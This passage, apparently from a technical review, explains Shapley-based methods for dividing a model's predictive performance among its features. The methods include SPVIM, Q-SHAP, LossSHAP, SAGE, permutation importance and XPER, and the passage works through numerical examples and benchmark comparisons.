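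The confidence intervals account for error from the limited data used to fit and score the models and from the sampling of coalitions. Williamson and Feng prove that the number of sampled coalitions only needs to grow in proportion to the number of observations, n. Sampling many more gains little because the error from the limited data remains. The proof assumes that the fitted models' error, relative to the best possible models, shrinks faster than n to the power −1/4, which is hard to check on real data. In simulations with boosted trees, which may not satisfy this assumption, the coverage of the 95% intervals still rose to the intended level as the sample grew.

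The same simulations show the proxy problem outside linear regression. Three of the 200 features affected the outcome. A fourth had no effect of its own but had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the three. Its true SPVIM was about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the feature it was correlated with.

Williamson and Feng also applied SPVIM to 4,000 records of intensive care patients, with 37 features and the AUC for predicting death in hospital as the performance measure. They ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, fitting models for 119 of the roughly 137 billion coalitions of features, which took two hours. A summary of the patient's Glasgow Coma Scale score, which measures consciousness, ranked first in both analyses, but it was the mean score with the trees and the maximum with the networks. The confidence intervals were quite wide, so a ranking of features by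 such shares that ignores the intervals probably reflects a lot of noise.

The two SPVIM rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.71, which means they put about 86% of the pairs of features in the same order. For mean absolute SHAP values, tau was 0.37, or about 69% of pairs. Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP values are poor proxies for population importance. This is fair, but the disagreement is not evidence that the SHAP values were wrong, because SHAP is supposed to describe each model separately, and the trees and the networks may have relied on different features.

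They also warn against reading SPVIM causally, since it reflects importance in the best predictive model, not the best causal one. This is hard to reconcile with Grömping's defence of LMG, which is the same quantity as SPVIM when the true relation is linear. The warning seems safer to follow, because the rain and the sensor get identical shares.

### Fast refitting for least squares

Fitting 2ⁿ models for n features is infeasible when n is large, but linear regression has enough structure that a very large number of refits takes little compute. Bell and colleagues combine several well-known tricks to divide a least-squares model's R-squared on test data among its features.

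The first step is to compress the data. The QR factorisation, a standard matrix operation, reduces a table with 100 features from 100,000 rows to 100. For any choice of coefficients, the sums of squared errors on the two tables differ by the same constant, so every later fit can use the small table.

The analyst can also save computation by fitting all the models for a given order together. These are the model with the first feature, the model with the first two, and so on up to all 100. A single further factorisation, with the columns in the right order, produces all 100 models with about as much computation as fitting one. Bell and colleagues then average over a sample of orders chosen to be more evenly spread than random draws. They can also pair each order with its reverse, which often speeds up convergence when the features are not too strongly related.

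With 100 features and 100,000 rows each of training and test data, their method took 67.4 milliseconds per feature order on a laptop-class processor. Fitting every model from scratch took 33.3 seconds, about 500 times as long. With 1,000 features and a million rows in each set, the method took just over four minutes on four graphics cards to bring the estimated overall error of the shares below 0.001.

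When R-squared is computed on test data, a feature's share can be negative even though the model is refitted for every coalition. In a small example with 50 training cases, 50 test cases and three correlated features, Bell and colleagues obtain shares of 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14, which sum to the test R-squared of 0.92. The negative share comes from the coalition containing only the third feature, where R-squared is −0.43. Adding that feature to the other two leaves R-squared unchanged to two decimal places, although Bell and colleagues describe it as "negatively affecting performance".

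This negative share is due to the small sample. Given the correlations and coefficients that generated the data, the third feature alone would have an R-squared of about 0.19 with unlimited data, and its share would be about +0.06. Almost all of that share is credit for its correlation with the other two features. A negative share in a refit attribution is therefore a sign of too little data, not evidence that the feature misleads the full model.

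### Q-SHAP and boosted trees

Boosted trees are among the most widely used models for tabular data, and no equivalent shortcut exists for refitting them. In *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees*, Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) present Q-SHAP, a method that is much faster than the alternatives. Like Williamson and Feng, they define the shares in terms of the best model for each coalition. But Q-SHAP derives each coalition's prediction from the ensemble the analyst has already trained, rather than fitting those models. It does this with the tree rule, which averages over the branches that depend on a withheld feature.

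Their example is a tree whose leaves predict 10, 20 and 30. With both features, the case reaches the leaf that predicts 20. Without the second feature, it could reach either the 20 leaf or the 30 leaf. Those leaves held equal numbers of training cases, so the prediction is their average, 25.

To divide the squared error, Jiang and colleagues expand it:

$$(y-m_S)^2=y^2-2y\,m_S+m_S^2$$

where m_S is the tree's prediction from the features in S. The y² term is the same for every coalition and drops out. Existing fast algorithms for SHAP already give the Shapley values of m_S. The new part is m_S². Since m_S is a sum over leaves, its square is a sum over pairs of leaves, and each pair involves only the features on the two paths that lead to them. Q-SHAP adds up the pairs without going through the coalitions, so its cost depends on the size of the tree and not on the number of features in the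 data.

In a boosted ensemble, each tree is trained to predict the errors left by the trees before it. Q-SHAP divides each tree's reduction in loss among the features separately, then adds up the results. In *qshap*, Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) present R and Python software for this and state that it involves no sampling or refitting.

The speed is impressive. Jiang and colleagues compared Q-SHAP in 2024 with software for SPVIM and for SAGE, the fixed-model method that estimates shares of the loss by sampling:

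| Data | Features | Q-SHAP | SAGE | SPVIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance costs | 8 | 32 seconds | 6 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Prostate cancer grade | 100 genes | 128 seconds | 43 minutes | 67 hours |
| Daily return of Nvidia shares | 100 other shares | 41 seconds | 26 hours | 138 hours |

The 2026 package is even faster for oblivious trees, in which all the questions at the same depth concern the same feature (the CatBoost library builds such trees). Cases that end in the same leaf have identical predictions for every coalition, so the package does the calculation once per leaf instead of once per case. This made it 26.5 to 590.9 times as fast as the original algorithm, and the shares matched to about fifteen decimal places. Increasing the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000 raised the running time from 0.09 to 0.14 seconds.

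Accuracy is harder to judge. In the 2024 simulations, where the true shares were known, Q-SHAP had the smallest bias of the three methods. For one linear model with a true R-squared of 0.889, the sum of its shares was 0.031 too high on average, while SAGE's was 0.053 too low and SPVIM's was 0.242 too high. However, all the features in these simulations were independent, so no feature was a proxy for another, and it hardly mattered whether the model was refitted or kept.

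The SPVIM figures are also suspicious. An excess of 0.242 means that the shares added up to about 1.13, more than all of the variance in the outcome. Williamson and Feng constrain the shares to add up to the full model's gain in R-squared, which cannot reach 1.13, and this suggests a problem with the software or its settings rather than with SPVIM as defined. On the prostate data, the SPVIM shares added up to −0.22, while the ensemble's total R-squared was 0.995. Gene expression is unlikely to predict cancer grade that well in new patients, so the 0.995 was almost certainly measured on the data used to fit the trees. SPVIM scores its models on unseen data, so its shares should not add up to 0.995 anyway.

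The main limitation concerns the proxy. Boosted trees with plenty of data would split on the cause almost every time, since it always predicts the outcome better. If the proxy never appears in a tree, Q-SHAP gives it exactly zero, whereas refitting gives it 40.5%. The zero results from which feature the algorithm happened to split on. Someone who dislikes crediting proxies may prefer it, but Q-SHAP would still credit a proxy that the trees used, even if they could have predicted the outcome as well without it.

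Dividing the loss tree by tree can also make the credit depend on the order in which the ensemble was built. When Q-SHAP withholds a feature from the fortieth tree, the errors that this tree is fitted to still come from 39 trees with all their features present. As an extreme example, suppose y = x₁ + x₂ without noise, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. By symmetry, each should get half the credit, both from refitting and from an ordinary fixed-model attribution of the finished model. But suppose the model is built by boosting with straight lines in one feature at a time, each at full strength, starting with x₁. The first line removes 95% of the variance, and the tree-by-tree division gives x₁ about 97% of the credit. At the small learning rates that people normally use, boosting alternates between the features and their shares are nearly equal.

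Q-SHAP is therefore exact in dividing the R-squared of a given ensemble, but not in estimating what the features could achieve. In the demonstration by Jiang and colleagues, 50 small trees predict house prices in 20,640 Californian districts with an R-squared of 0.765. Q-SHAP attributes 0.466 of this to median income, 0.115 to proximity to the ocean, 0.067 to longitude and 0.059 to latitude. These values measure how much each feature contributed to this ensemble's fit on its training data. If the analyst refitted without ocean proximity, the new trees could recover much of its contribution from longitude and latitude, and a refit attribution would account for that.

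*Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (Redell, 2019) describes an earlier shortcut that departs even further from refitting. The method starts from SHAP values that the analyst has already computed. It subtracts one feature's SHAP values from the predictions, measures how much the variance of the errors grows, and rescales the results so that they add up to a version of R-squared that always lies between 0 and 1. The resulting shares are not Shapley values of R-squared, because the method removes each feature only from the full model, and the shares add up only because they are rescaled. If removing a feature makes the errors smaller, the method sets its share to zero. In the running example, the true R-squared in deployment is −0.67 because of x₂, but the method would report an R-squared of 0.29, attribute all of it to x₁, and give x₂ a share of zero.

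### What the data hold

de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, argue that only refitting can reveal which features belong to the process that generated the data. Suppose the outcome depends on x₁ and x₂, and the data also include x₃, a slightly noisy copy of their sum. Boosted trees will choose x₃ for their first split, because no other single feature predicts the outcome so well. Withholding x₃ from the finished model then does damage, so x₃ looks important, although a new model could do without it.

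The opposite mistake is also possible. Researchers checking medical data for racial bias might fit a model that does not use race because a patient's address and medical history stand in for it. An attribution of that one model would give race no credit, and the researchers might think there was no bias.

The argument for refitting is convincing, but it applies most directly to removing a feature from the full set. Refitting without x₃ does not lower R-squared when x₁ and x₂ remain. The feature still gets a positive share because the Shapley average includes coalitions that lack x₁ or x₂, where adding x₃ raises R-squared. A positive refit share therefore shows that a feature carries information about the outcome, but not that it belongs in the final model.

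Refitting is well suited to deciding which measurements to collect, or which ones a future model might use. But it replaces the existing model with a new one for every coalition, so it is unsuitable for explaining why that model fails. Bank supervisors and validation teams need to know why a given model works or doesn't, so *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* keeps the trained model instead of refitting it.

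In the running example, refitting gives each feature 1/3 of R-squared on the validation data. On the deployment data, where y = x₁ − x₂ + noise, each refitted model that includes x₂ gives it a negative coefficient, so the shares are again 1/3 and 1/3 and don't show that the deployed model fails. The deployed model's own shares were 1/3 and −1, so the two attributions differ only for x₂, by 4/3. This difference equals the gain in R-squared from refitting, which raises it from −2/3 to 2/3. An analyst who saw only the −1 might drop x₂ from the model, which would raise R-squared to only 1/3, whereas refitting with both features would raise it to 2/3.

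## Dividing the loss of one trained model, case by case and on average

A fixed-model attribution can divide the average loss over a whole dataset, as in the running example, or the loss of a single prediction.

### The loss of a single prediction

Take a case from deployment with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and outcome y = −1. The model f = x₁ + x₂ predicts 3, while its average prediction is 0. The value of a coalition is the baseline loss minus the loss when the model has only the features in S:

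$$v(S)=\ell(f_\varnothing,y)-\ell(f_S(x_S),y)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, f_∅ is the average prediction and f_S is the partial prediction from the features in S. With squared error, the four coalitions look like this:

| Features known | Prediction | Squared error | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| x₂ | 2 | 9 | −8 |
| Both | 3 | 16 | −15 |

x₁ raises the error by 3 if it joins first and by 7 if it joins second, which averages 5. x₂ raises it by 8 or by 12, which averages 10. The shares are therefore −5 and −10, and they account for the whole rise from 1 to 16.

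Lundberg, Erion and colleagues proposed explaining a model's loss this way in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). They included it as an option in TreeExplainer, their method for tree-based models, and used it to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. Covert and colleagues list it as LossSHAP.

The arithmetic is right, but the −5 for x₁ looks unfair because it gives x₁ a third of the blame for an error that comes entirely from x₂. In deployment y = x₁ − x₂ + noise, and here the outcome is exactly 1 − 2, so the noise is zero. The model has the effect of x₁ right, which leaves x₂ as the only source of error.

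### Why one case cannot single out the culprit

Suppose that each feature j adds a fixed amount a_j to the prediction, whatever else the model knows. Write b for the baseline prediction and A_S for the sum of the a_j in coalition S. The reduction in squared error is then

$$v(S)=(y-b)^2-(y-b-A_S)^2=2(y-b)A_S-A_S^2$$

By linearity, the two terms can be divided separately. In the first, each feature simply gets 2(y − b)a_j. The second expands into a square a_j² for each feature and a product 2a_i a_j for each pair. A feature keeps its own square, and each pair splits its product equally, so feature j gets a_j times the sum of all the effects, or a_j(f(x) − b). Subtracting this from the first term gives

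$$\phi_j=a_j\left[(y-b)+(y-f(x))\right]$$

The a_j are the output attributions. The bracket is the model's error plus the baseline's error, and it is the same for every feature. In the example it is −1 − 4 = −5, so multiplying the output shares of 1 and 2 by it gives loss shares of −5 and −10.

The bracket is also twice the distance from the outcome to the midpoint between the baseline and the prediction. If the outcome lies on the prediction's side of that midpoint, the model beat the baseline, and the features that pushed the prediction in the direction it moved from the baseline get the credit. If it lies on the baseline's side, they get the blame. x₁ pushed the prediction up, and the prediction was much too high, so x₁ shares the blame.

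So for one case with additive effects, LossSHAP provides only one number beyond the output attribution, and that number describes the prediction as a whole. Someone who uses LossSHAP to investigate one terrible prediction will find that the features that contributed most to the loss are those that moved the prediction most, which SHAP would already have shown.

### What averaging adds

Here are four deployment cases without noise:

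| x₁, x₂ | Outcome | Prediction | Output shares | Bracket | Loss shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1, 1 | −2 | −2, −2 |
| 1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1, −1 | 4 | 4, −4 |
| −1, 1 | −2 | 0 | −1, 1 | −4 | 4, −4 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1, −1 | 2 | −2, −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, −3 |

Only the two middle cases distinguish between the features, because there the features push in opposite directions and the outcome follows x₁ both times. The averages, 1 and −3, equal the risk game's shares for the whole deployment distribution.

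In general, when b is the model's average prediction, the average share of feature j is

$$2\operatorname{Cov}(a_j,y)-\operatorname{Cov}(a_j,f(x))$$

A feature gets a positive share if its effects on the prediction vary with the outcome strongly enough, and a negative one if they don't. This can't be determined from a single case.

Seeing the difference can take a fair number of cases. With normally distributed features and noise, x₁ gets a negative share in about 41% of deployment cases even though it helps on average, and x₂ gets a positive share in about 20%. The standard deviation of x₁'s single-case share is 3.9, so an average over 100 cases has a standard error of 0.39, while the true value is 1.

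The shares are just as uneven in real data. The software by Jiang and colleagues can return the shares for every case, and they print those for the first six districts in their model of Californian house prices. Median income is by far the most useful feature overall, but it worsens the fit in two of the six districts and improves it in the other four. Its share in the first district is about nine times its average over all districts.

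### Interactions and other losses

The simple formula fails when the features' effects on the prediction are not additive. In the land example, suppose the largest plot sells for 45 thousand, halfway between the baseline of 30 and the prediction of 60. The bracket is then zero, so the formula gives both features a share of zero. But the squared errors are 225 with no measurements, 0 with length, 25 with width and 225 with both. Length lowers the error by 225 if added first and raises it by 200 if added second, so its share is +12.5. Width's share is −12.5, even though both features raised the prediction.

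Correlated features cause the same trouble under conditional removal, even in a linear model, because knowing one feature changes the guess about the other.

For squared error, the expansion that Jiang and colleagues use in Q-SHAP still gives an exact formula. Each feature's share of the loss reduction is 2y times its share of the prediction, minus its share of the squared prediction, where y is the outcome. For a given case, the loss share is therefore a linear function of y. For the largest plot, length gets 35y − 1,562.5 and width gets 25y − 1,137.5, with y in thousands. An analyst could compute both formulas when the model makes its prediction and insert the value of y once the plot is sold.

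Other losses do not even keep the proportions of the output shares for additive models. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 again, but an outcome of 1, the shares under squared error are −1 and −2, in proportion to the output shares. The absolute error is 1 with no features, 0 with x₁, 1 with x₂ and 2 with both. Feature x₁ lowers this error by 1 when added first and raises it by 1 when added second, so its share is 0 and x₂ gets the entire −1.

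Lundberg and colleagues ran into this problem with trees. Their fast algorithm for predictions does not work for a loss, and they found no simple way to correct its results exactly for a non-linear function of the output. They used Independent Tree SHAP instead, which compares the case with one background row at a time, computes output shares for that pair, and converts them to loss shares with an approximation from an earlier method for neural networks. It then averages the loss shares over the background rows (they used 200). The method requires marginal removal. *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that the official software can explain squared loss only with marginal removal, because the mode based on the tree rule works only for predictions.

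### Averaging before or after the loss

LossSHAP as defined above averages the predictions over the withheld features and then computes the loss. For squared loss, *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection* instead defines the value function by computing the loss for each background row and then averaging the losses.

For the case with x = (1, 2) and y = −1, the second approach gives a baseline loss of 3 instead of 1. The extra 2 is the variance of the model's predictions. The shares become −4 and −9 instead of −5 and −10. With independent features and additive effects, averaging after computing the loss raises each feature's share by the variance of its effect on the prediction.

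Averaging losses rather than predictions can hide the harm a feature does. Suppose the outcome is y = x₁ + noise, so that x₂ is irrelevant, but the model still adds it. Removing x₂ would lower the average loss from 2 to 1. If the analyst averages predictions first, x₂ correctly gets an average share of −1. If the analyst averages losses, x₂ gets 0 and looks useless rather than harmful. It's worth checking which method a program uses before concluding that a feature does no harm.

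### SAGE, the average over the data

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) values are LossSHAP values averaged over the data. Covert and colleagues define them directly from the risk:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\right]$$

The two definitions agree because the Shapley value is linear. The shares add up to the risk of the model's average prediction minus the model's own risk.

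SAGE values don't depend on the scale used to record a feature. If a biologist replaces gene counts with their logarithms and adjusts the model to undo the change, every share stays the same. Under conditional removal, two features that determine each other exactly get equal shares, even if the model uses only one of them. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this credit for unused features as a drawback of conditional SAGE. Marginal removal avoids it.

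### What the shares mean for the best possible model

Covert and colleagues distinguish between the predictive power that a particular model gets from a set of features and the most that any model could get from them. A refit attribution is meant to measure the second quantity. The two are equal for an optimal model, so its SAGE values describe both the model and the data.

Consider a classifier with log loss. The best possible one outputs the true probability of each class, p(y | x). Conditional removal averages these probabilities over the withheld features, which gives p(y | x_S), the best possible classifier for the features in S. Its average log loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | X_S), the uncertainty about the class that remains once S is known. With no features the loss is H(Y). The difference is the mutual information between the class and the known features:

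$$v(S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X_S)=I(Y;X_S)$$

Adding feature i to S raises this by I(Y; X_i | X_S), the information that i provides beyond S. The SAGE value is the average of these gains, with the weights w(S) from the Shapley formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w(S)\,I(Y;X_i\mid X_S)$$

For example, let the features be two fair coins, and let Y be 1 when they differ. Without seeing either coin, the best prediction has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. One coin reveals nothing about Y, but both together determine it. Each coin therefore contributes 0 when it comes first and 0.693 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.347. Now let Y be the first coin, and let the second feature be an exact copy of it. Each feature contributes 0.693 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its share is again 0.347. Dropping one feature would raise the loss from 0 to 0.693 in the first case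 but leave it at 0 in the second. The shares are the same in both cases, so deciding which features to drop also requires looking at the losses of the coalitions.

For squared error, the best model is the conditional expectation, and v(S) is the variance of E[Y | X_S], as with Shapley effects. The gain from adding feature i is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S,X_i]\mid X_S\right)\right]$$

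This is the average variation in the best prediction that comes from learning X_i when S is already known. Neither this gain nor the conditional mutual information can be negative. A SAGE value under conditional removal that is too far below zero to be sampling error therefore means the model is not optimal for the data at hand. The −3 for x₂ in deployment is an example. A model can also be suboptimal without having any negative shares, as the lazy model f = x₁ was.

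No fitted model is optimal, so it matters how quickly the interpretation fails as a model departs from the optimum. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that, under squared error, conditional SAGE values converge to the population's Shapley shares if the fitted model converges to the best one. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) describes the remaining gap as a weighted average of differences in excess risk (how much worse the model does than the best possible one), plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

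In the running example, the model's partial predictions in deployment have no excess risk when x₂ is absent and an excess of 4 whenever it is present (6 instead of 2, and 5 instead of 1). The best model would give x₂ a share of 1, but this excess reduces the share to 1 − 4 = −3. Adding x₁ doesn't change the excess, so its share is correct. A bad model's SAGE values can therefore still be quite accurate for the features it uses well.

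### Estimating SAGE values by sampling

Exact SAGE values need every coalition and, for most models, an average over the withheld features for each case. The algorithm by Covert and colleagues samples both:

1. Compute the model's average prediction.
2. Draw one case from the data and one random order of the features. Record the loss of the average prediction for that case.
3. Reveal the features one at a time in that order. After each one, fill in the features that are still hidden from a number of background rows, average the resulting predictions and compute the loss. The fall in the loss since the previous step is one observation of that feature's contribution.
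4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the observations for each feature.

If the algorithm draws the case with x = (1, 2) and y = −1 and the order x₂, x₁, the loss goes from 1 to 9 to 16, so this pass records −8 for x₂ and −7 for x₁. The next pass uses a different case and probably a different order, so the algorithm never finishes explaining any particular case.

That is why the method is fast. In deployment, the observations for x₁ have a variance of 16. Computing each case's share exactly, using both orders, would reduce this only to 15, because nearly all of the variation comes from differences between cases. Computation is therefore better spent on new cases than on exact shares for cases already sampled. With more features, the choice of order will usually matter more, but the same principle applies.

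The variance of an estimate after n passes is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one observation, so halving the standard error takes four times as many passes. Covert and colleagues estimate σ while the algorithm runs and stop when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction of the range of the estimates, for instance 1%. In deployment the range is 4 and the larger σ is about 4.9, so the rule would stop the algorithm after roughly 15,000 passes. At validation both shares are 1, so the range is close to zero and the rule would practically never stop the algorithm. The rule therefore also needs an upper limit on the number of passes.

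Each pass can take a lot of computation. For a bank marketing dataset with 16 features, Covert and colleagues used 512 background rows, which requires about 8,000 model evaluations per pass.

### What the confidence intervals leave out

The same standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for each share, the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√n. Here n is the number of passes, which draw repeatedly from the same test cases, so with enough computing time the interval shrinks toward zero even if there are only 100 cases, as in the credit data that Covert and colleagues used. The interval leaves out the error from having a limited number of test cases. In the running example, 100 deployment cases leave a standard error of about 0.39 in the share of x₁ however long the algorithm runs.

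Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) do not offer these intervals as statistical inference in *xplainfi*, their R package for performance-based importance, "because their coverage is unclear". The package can instead compute intervals by refitting the model on many subsamples, although they call this experimental for anything except permutation importance. Those intervals also concern the learning algorithm, so they don't help someone who wants to explain one deployed model.

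Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, proves that the confidence intervals for a closely related quantity have the right coverage in large samples. The standard error comes from the variation of the shares across cases, which the original intervals omit. In simulations with 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. However, Gnasso's value function is equivalent to the one for Shapley effects, so the intervals are for an attribution of the model's output.

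One part of the method, Gnasso's bias correction, would also work under squared error when the errors are measured from the true outcome. Squaring the error of an average of B random predictions overstates the loss by their variance divided by B. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the predictions into two halves, averaging each half separately and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one.

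Too few labelled cases can also be the main problem. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) considers data from several sites where only a small sample has both outcomes and all the features. It examines whether the incomplete data from the other sites can reduce the variance of loss-based Shapley values without biasing them.

### Permutation importance as a cheaper alternative

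Permutation importance needs no coalitions. In symbols, the score from shuffling feature j is

$$\text{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}),Y)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

Here the tilde marks the shuffled feature, and X₋ⱼ denotes all the others. Shuffling each of 20 features once takes 20 extra runs over the test data. The SAGE estimator in xplainfi evaluates one coalition for each feature in each order, plus one more, so 20 features and 50 orders require 1,001 evaluations. Each evaluation also requires averaging over background rows.

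The faster method measures a different quantity for two reasons. It removes each feature only from the full model, so the scores need not add up to any particular total. It also gives each case one random replacement value and averages only after computing the losses.

For independent features with additive effects under squared error, permutation importance equals the SAGE value plus the variance of the feature's effect on the prediction. For x₂ that variance is 1, so shuffling it changed the loss by 2 and −2 when its shares were 1 and −3. The added variance also causes the blind spot described above. If the model adds an irrelevant x₂ to its predictions, shuffling x₂ replaces one irrelevant number with another, so its permutation importance is zero even though the feature doubles the loss.

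Burk and colleagues give an example in which permutation importance scores add up to too much. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise, and the inputs to a random forest also include x₂, which is correlated with x₁, and an irrelevant x₄. The scores are 6.67 for x₁, 1.82 for x₃, 0.15 for x₂ and almost zero for x₄. They sum to about 8.6, but the variance of the outcome is only about 5, so no model could reduce the squared error by more than that. The scores are therefore not shares of the model's performance, but they still rank the features sensibly, and permutation importance is often good enough for a quick check of which features matter.

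### The 2020 benchmarks

Covert and colleagues tested whether the summed importance of a set of features predicts how well a model can perform with that set. They drew random subsets of features (5,000 for most datasets and 1,500 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits), trained a new model on each, and correlated each model's performance with the total importance of its features.

| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation importance | One-feature models | Leaving one out and refitting |
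|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 50 | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.872 | −0.037 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.487 | 0.486 | 0.487 | −0.454 |

SAGE was best or nearly best everywhere, but its lead over permutation importance was tiny. The high correlations are also less impressive than they look. Covert and colleagues chose the size of each subset uniformly at random, so some subsets had almost all the features and others had hardly any. Larger subsets generally perform better, so giving every feature a score of 1 would probably have produced quite high correlations too.

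On MNIST the three leading methods were all close to 0.49. A likely reason is that once a classifier has enough of the 784 pixels, the rest barely help, and no sum of fixed scores can follow a curve that flattens out like this. The researchers learned almost nothing from leaving out one pixel and refitting, because the neighbouring pixels made up for the missing one.

Other results on MNIST showed clearer differences between the methods. Permutation importance gave noisy and often negative scores to pixels in the centre of the image, while SAGE gave them plausible positive scores. When Covert and colleagues retrained models on only each method's highest-ranked pixels, SAGE's pixels gave the best accuracy. One-feature models were better at finding pixels that could safely be ignored.

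These tests used accurate models and judged the scores by how well retrained models performed, so they measure how well a fixed-model attribution can replace refitting when the model is good, but not whether it explains a bad model's errors. Covert and colleagues examined that separately by corrupting single features.

The saving in computation was much larger than the gain in accuracy. Averaging local LossSHAP values took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as the sampling algorithm to reach the same SAGE values. Part of this gap arose because each local explanation had to converge before it entered the average, and Covert and colleagues acknowledge that a looser criterion would have favoured the local method. But explanations that had barely converged would be useless for individual cases, so an analyst who wants both local and global shares still has to run each local explanation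 to convergence.

### Faster and streaming estimators

Choosing the background rows better can save time. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, replaced random background rows with a small set selected to resemble the full data. The selection took less than a second for 20,000 rows. On five datasets, this method reduced the error in SAGE values by 21% to 44% compared with random rows, measured against the values from the full validation data. Across the explanation methods they tested, it often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half or a third of the rows.

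This improvement takes about three extra lines of code and works with any model, but it only makes marginal removal more precise. If the features are strongly correlated, the method will still combine them in unrealistic ways, even with better background rows.

For boosted trees and squared error, Q-SHAP gives both local and global shares without any background rows.

Models that run on a continuous stream of data need another approach, because both the data and the model may change during the computation. *iSAGE* (2023) introduced an estimator that updates the SAGE values as each new case arrives. For comparison, it also defined a simpler method that recomputes SAGE over a sliding window of recent cases, but this soon requires too much computation.

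A shorter sliding window detects a change sooner but gives a noisier estimate. When x₂ reverses its effect in the running example, its share falls from 1 to −3 as deployment cases replace validation cases, passing −1 when half the cases in the window are new. This takes a tenth as long with a window of 100 cases as with one of 1,000, but once the window is full of deployment cases, the standard error of the share is about 0.48 instead of 0.15.

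## Dividing AUC, Sharpe ratio and other scores of a whole sample

An average loss is easy to divide because each case has its own loss, so the analyst can compute shares case by case and average them. This doesn't work directly for AUC or the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance.

AUC depends on comparisons between cases. In the earlier example, two defaulters scored 0.9 and 0.4 and two repayers scored 0.6 and 0.1, which gives an AUC of 0.75. Suppose we split these four borrowers into one group with the scores 0.9 and 0.6 and another with 0.4 and 0.1. The defaulter scores higher in both groups, so each group's AUC is 1, and the average is also 1. The average leaves out the only pair in the wrong order, 0.4 and 0.6, because those two borrowers are in different groups.

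The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Suppose a portfolio beats the safe asset by 1% in one month and 3% in the next. The mean is 2%, the standard deviation is 1% and the ratio is 2. With another predictor, the portfolio beats the safe asset by 2% and 8%, so the mean is 5%, the standard deviation is 3% and the ratio is 1.67. The predictor raised the return in both months but lowered the Sharpe ratio, so no average of its monthly gains can measure its effect on the ratio.

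The Shapley formula can divide scores such as AUC and the Sharpe ratio, since v(S) can be any number. The score of a coalition with no features needs care, as does the question of whether a single case can have a share.

### XPER and its baseline

In *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, Hué, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin present XPER (eXplainable PERformance), a fixed-model attribution for any score that they can write as an average of contributions from individual cases. Its value function is

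$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{y,x_S}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{\bar S}}\left[G(y;x_S,x_{\bar S})\right]$$

G is one case's contribution to the score, and S̄ is the set of withheld features. The inner average is over values of those features, using marginal removal, and the outer average is over the cases.

With no features kept, all the inputs are unrelated to the outcome, so the baseline is the score that the same model would get if outcomes were independent of its features. The baseline AUC is 0.5. The baseline sensitivity (the proportion of positive cases that a classifier flags) is the proportion of all cases that it flags, and the baseline precision (the proportion of flagged cases that are positive) is the proportion of positives in the data. A classifier that flagged the same number of cases at random would get these scores too. The score can also be a lender's profit, and the shares are then in dollars.

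To illustrate the method, the authors simulate a classifier with three independent features. The first two have the same true effect, but the first varies slightly more (a variance of 1.2 instead of 1). The third has no effect. They train a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, on 700 cases and test it on 300. In the first simulated sample, the AUC divides like this:

$$0.7775 = 0.4984 + 0.1716 + 0.1098 - 0.0023$$

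The first number on the right is the baseline, and the others are the three features' shares. The baseline is close to 0.5 and the useless feature gets almost nothing, as it should. The first feature gets 62% of the gain, which the paper attributes to its larger variance. But a variance of 1.2 instead of 1 should give it only about 55%, so the rest is probably due to chance. Across 5,000 simulated samples, its share ranges from roughly 0.05 to 0.25, so 300 test cases are too few to rank two features this similar.

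### Writing AUC as an average

In *Appendices to “Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance”*, Hué, Hurlin and colleagues show how to fit AUC into this scheme. When there are as many defaulters as repayers, a defaulter's contribution is the fraction of repayers who score lower, and a repayer's contribution is the fraction of defaulters who score higher. The borrowers who scored 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 contribute 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which average to the AUC of 0.75. If the two classes differ in size, the formula rescales the contributions so that they still average to the AUC.

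So a single borrower can have a share of AUC, but that share depends on who else is in the sample. If a third repayer with a score of 0.95 joined the four borrowers, the contribution of the defaulter with a score of 0.9 would change, even though that defaulter's score and outcome stayed the same.

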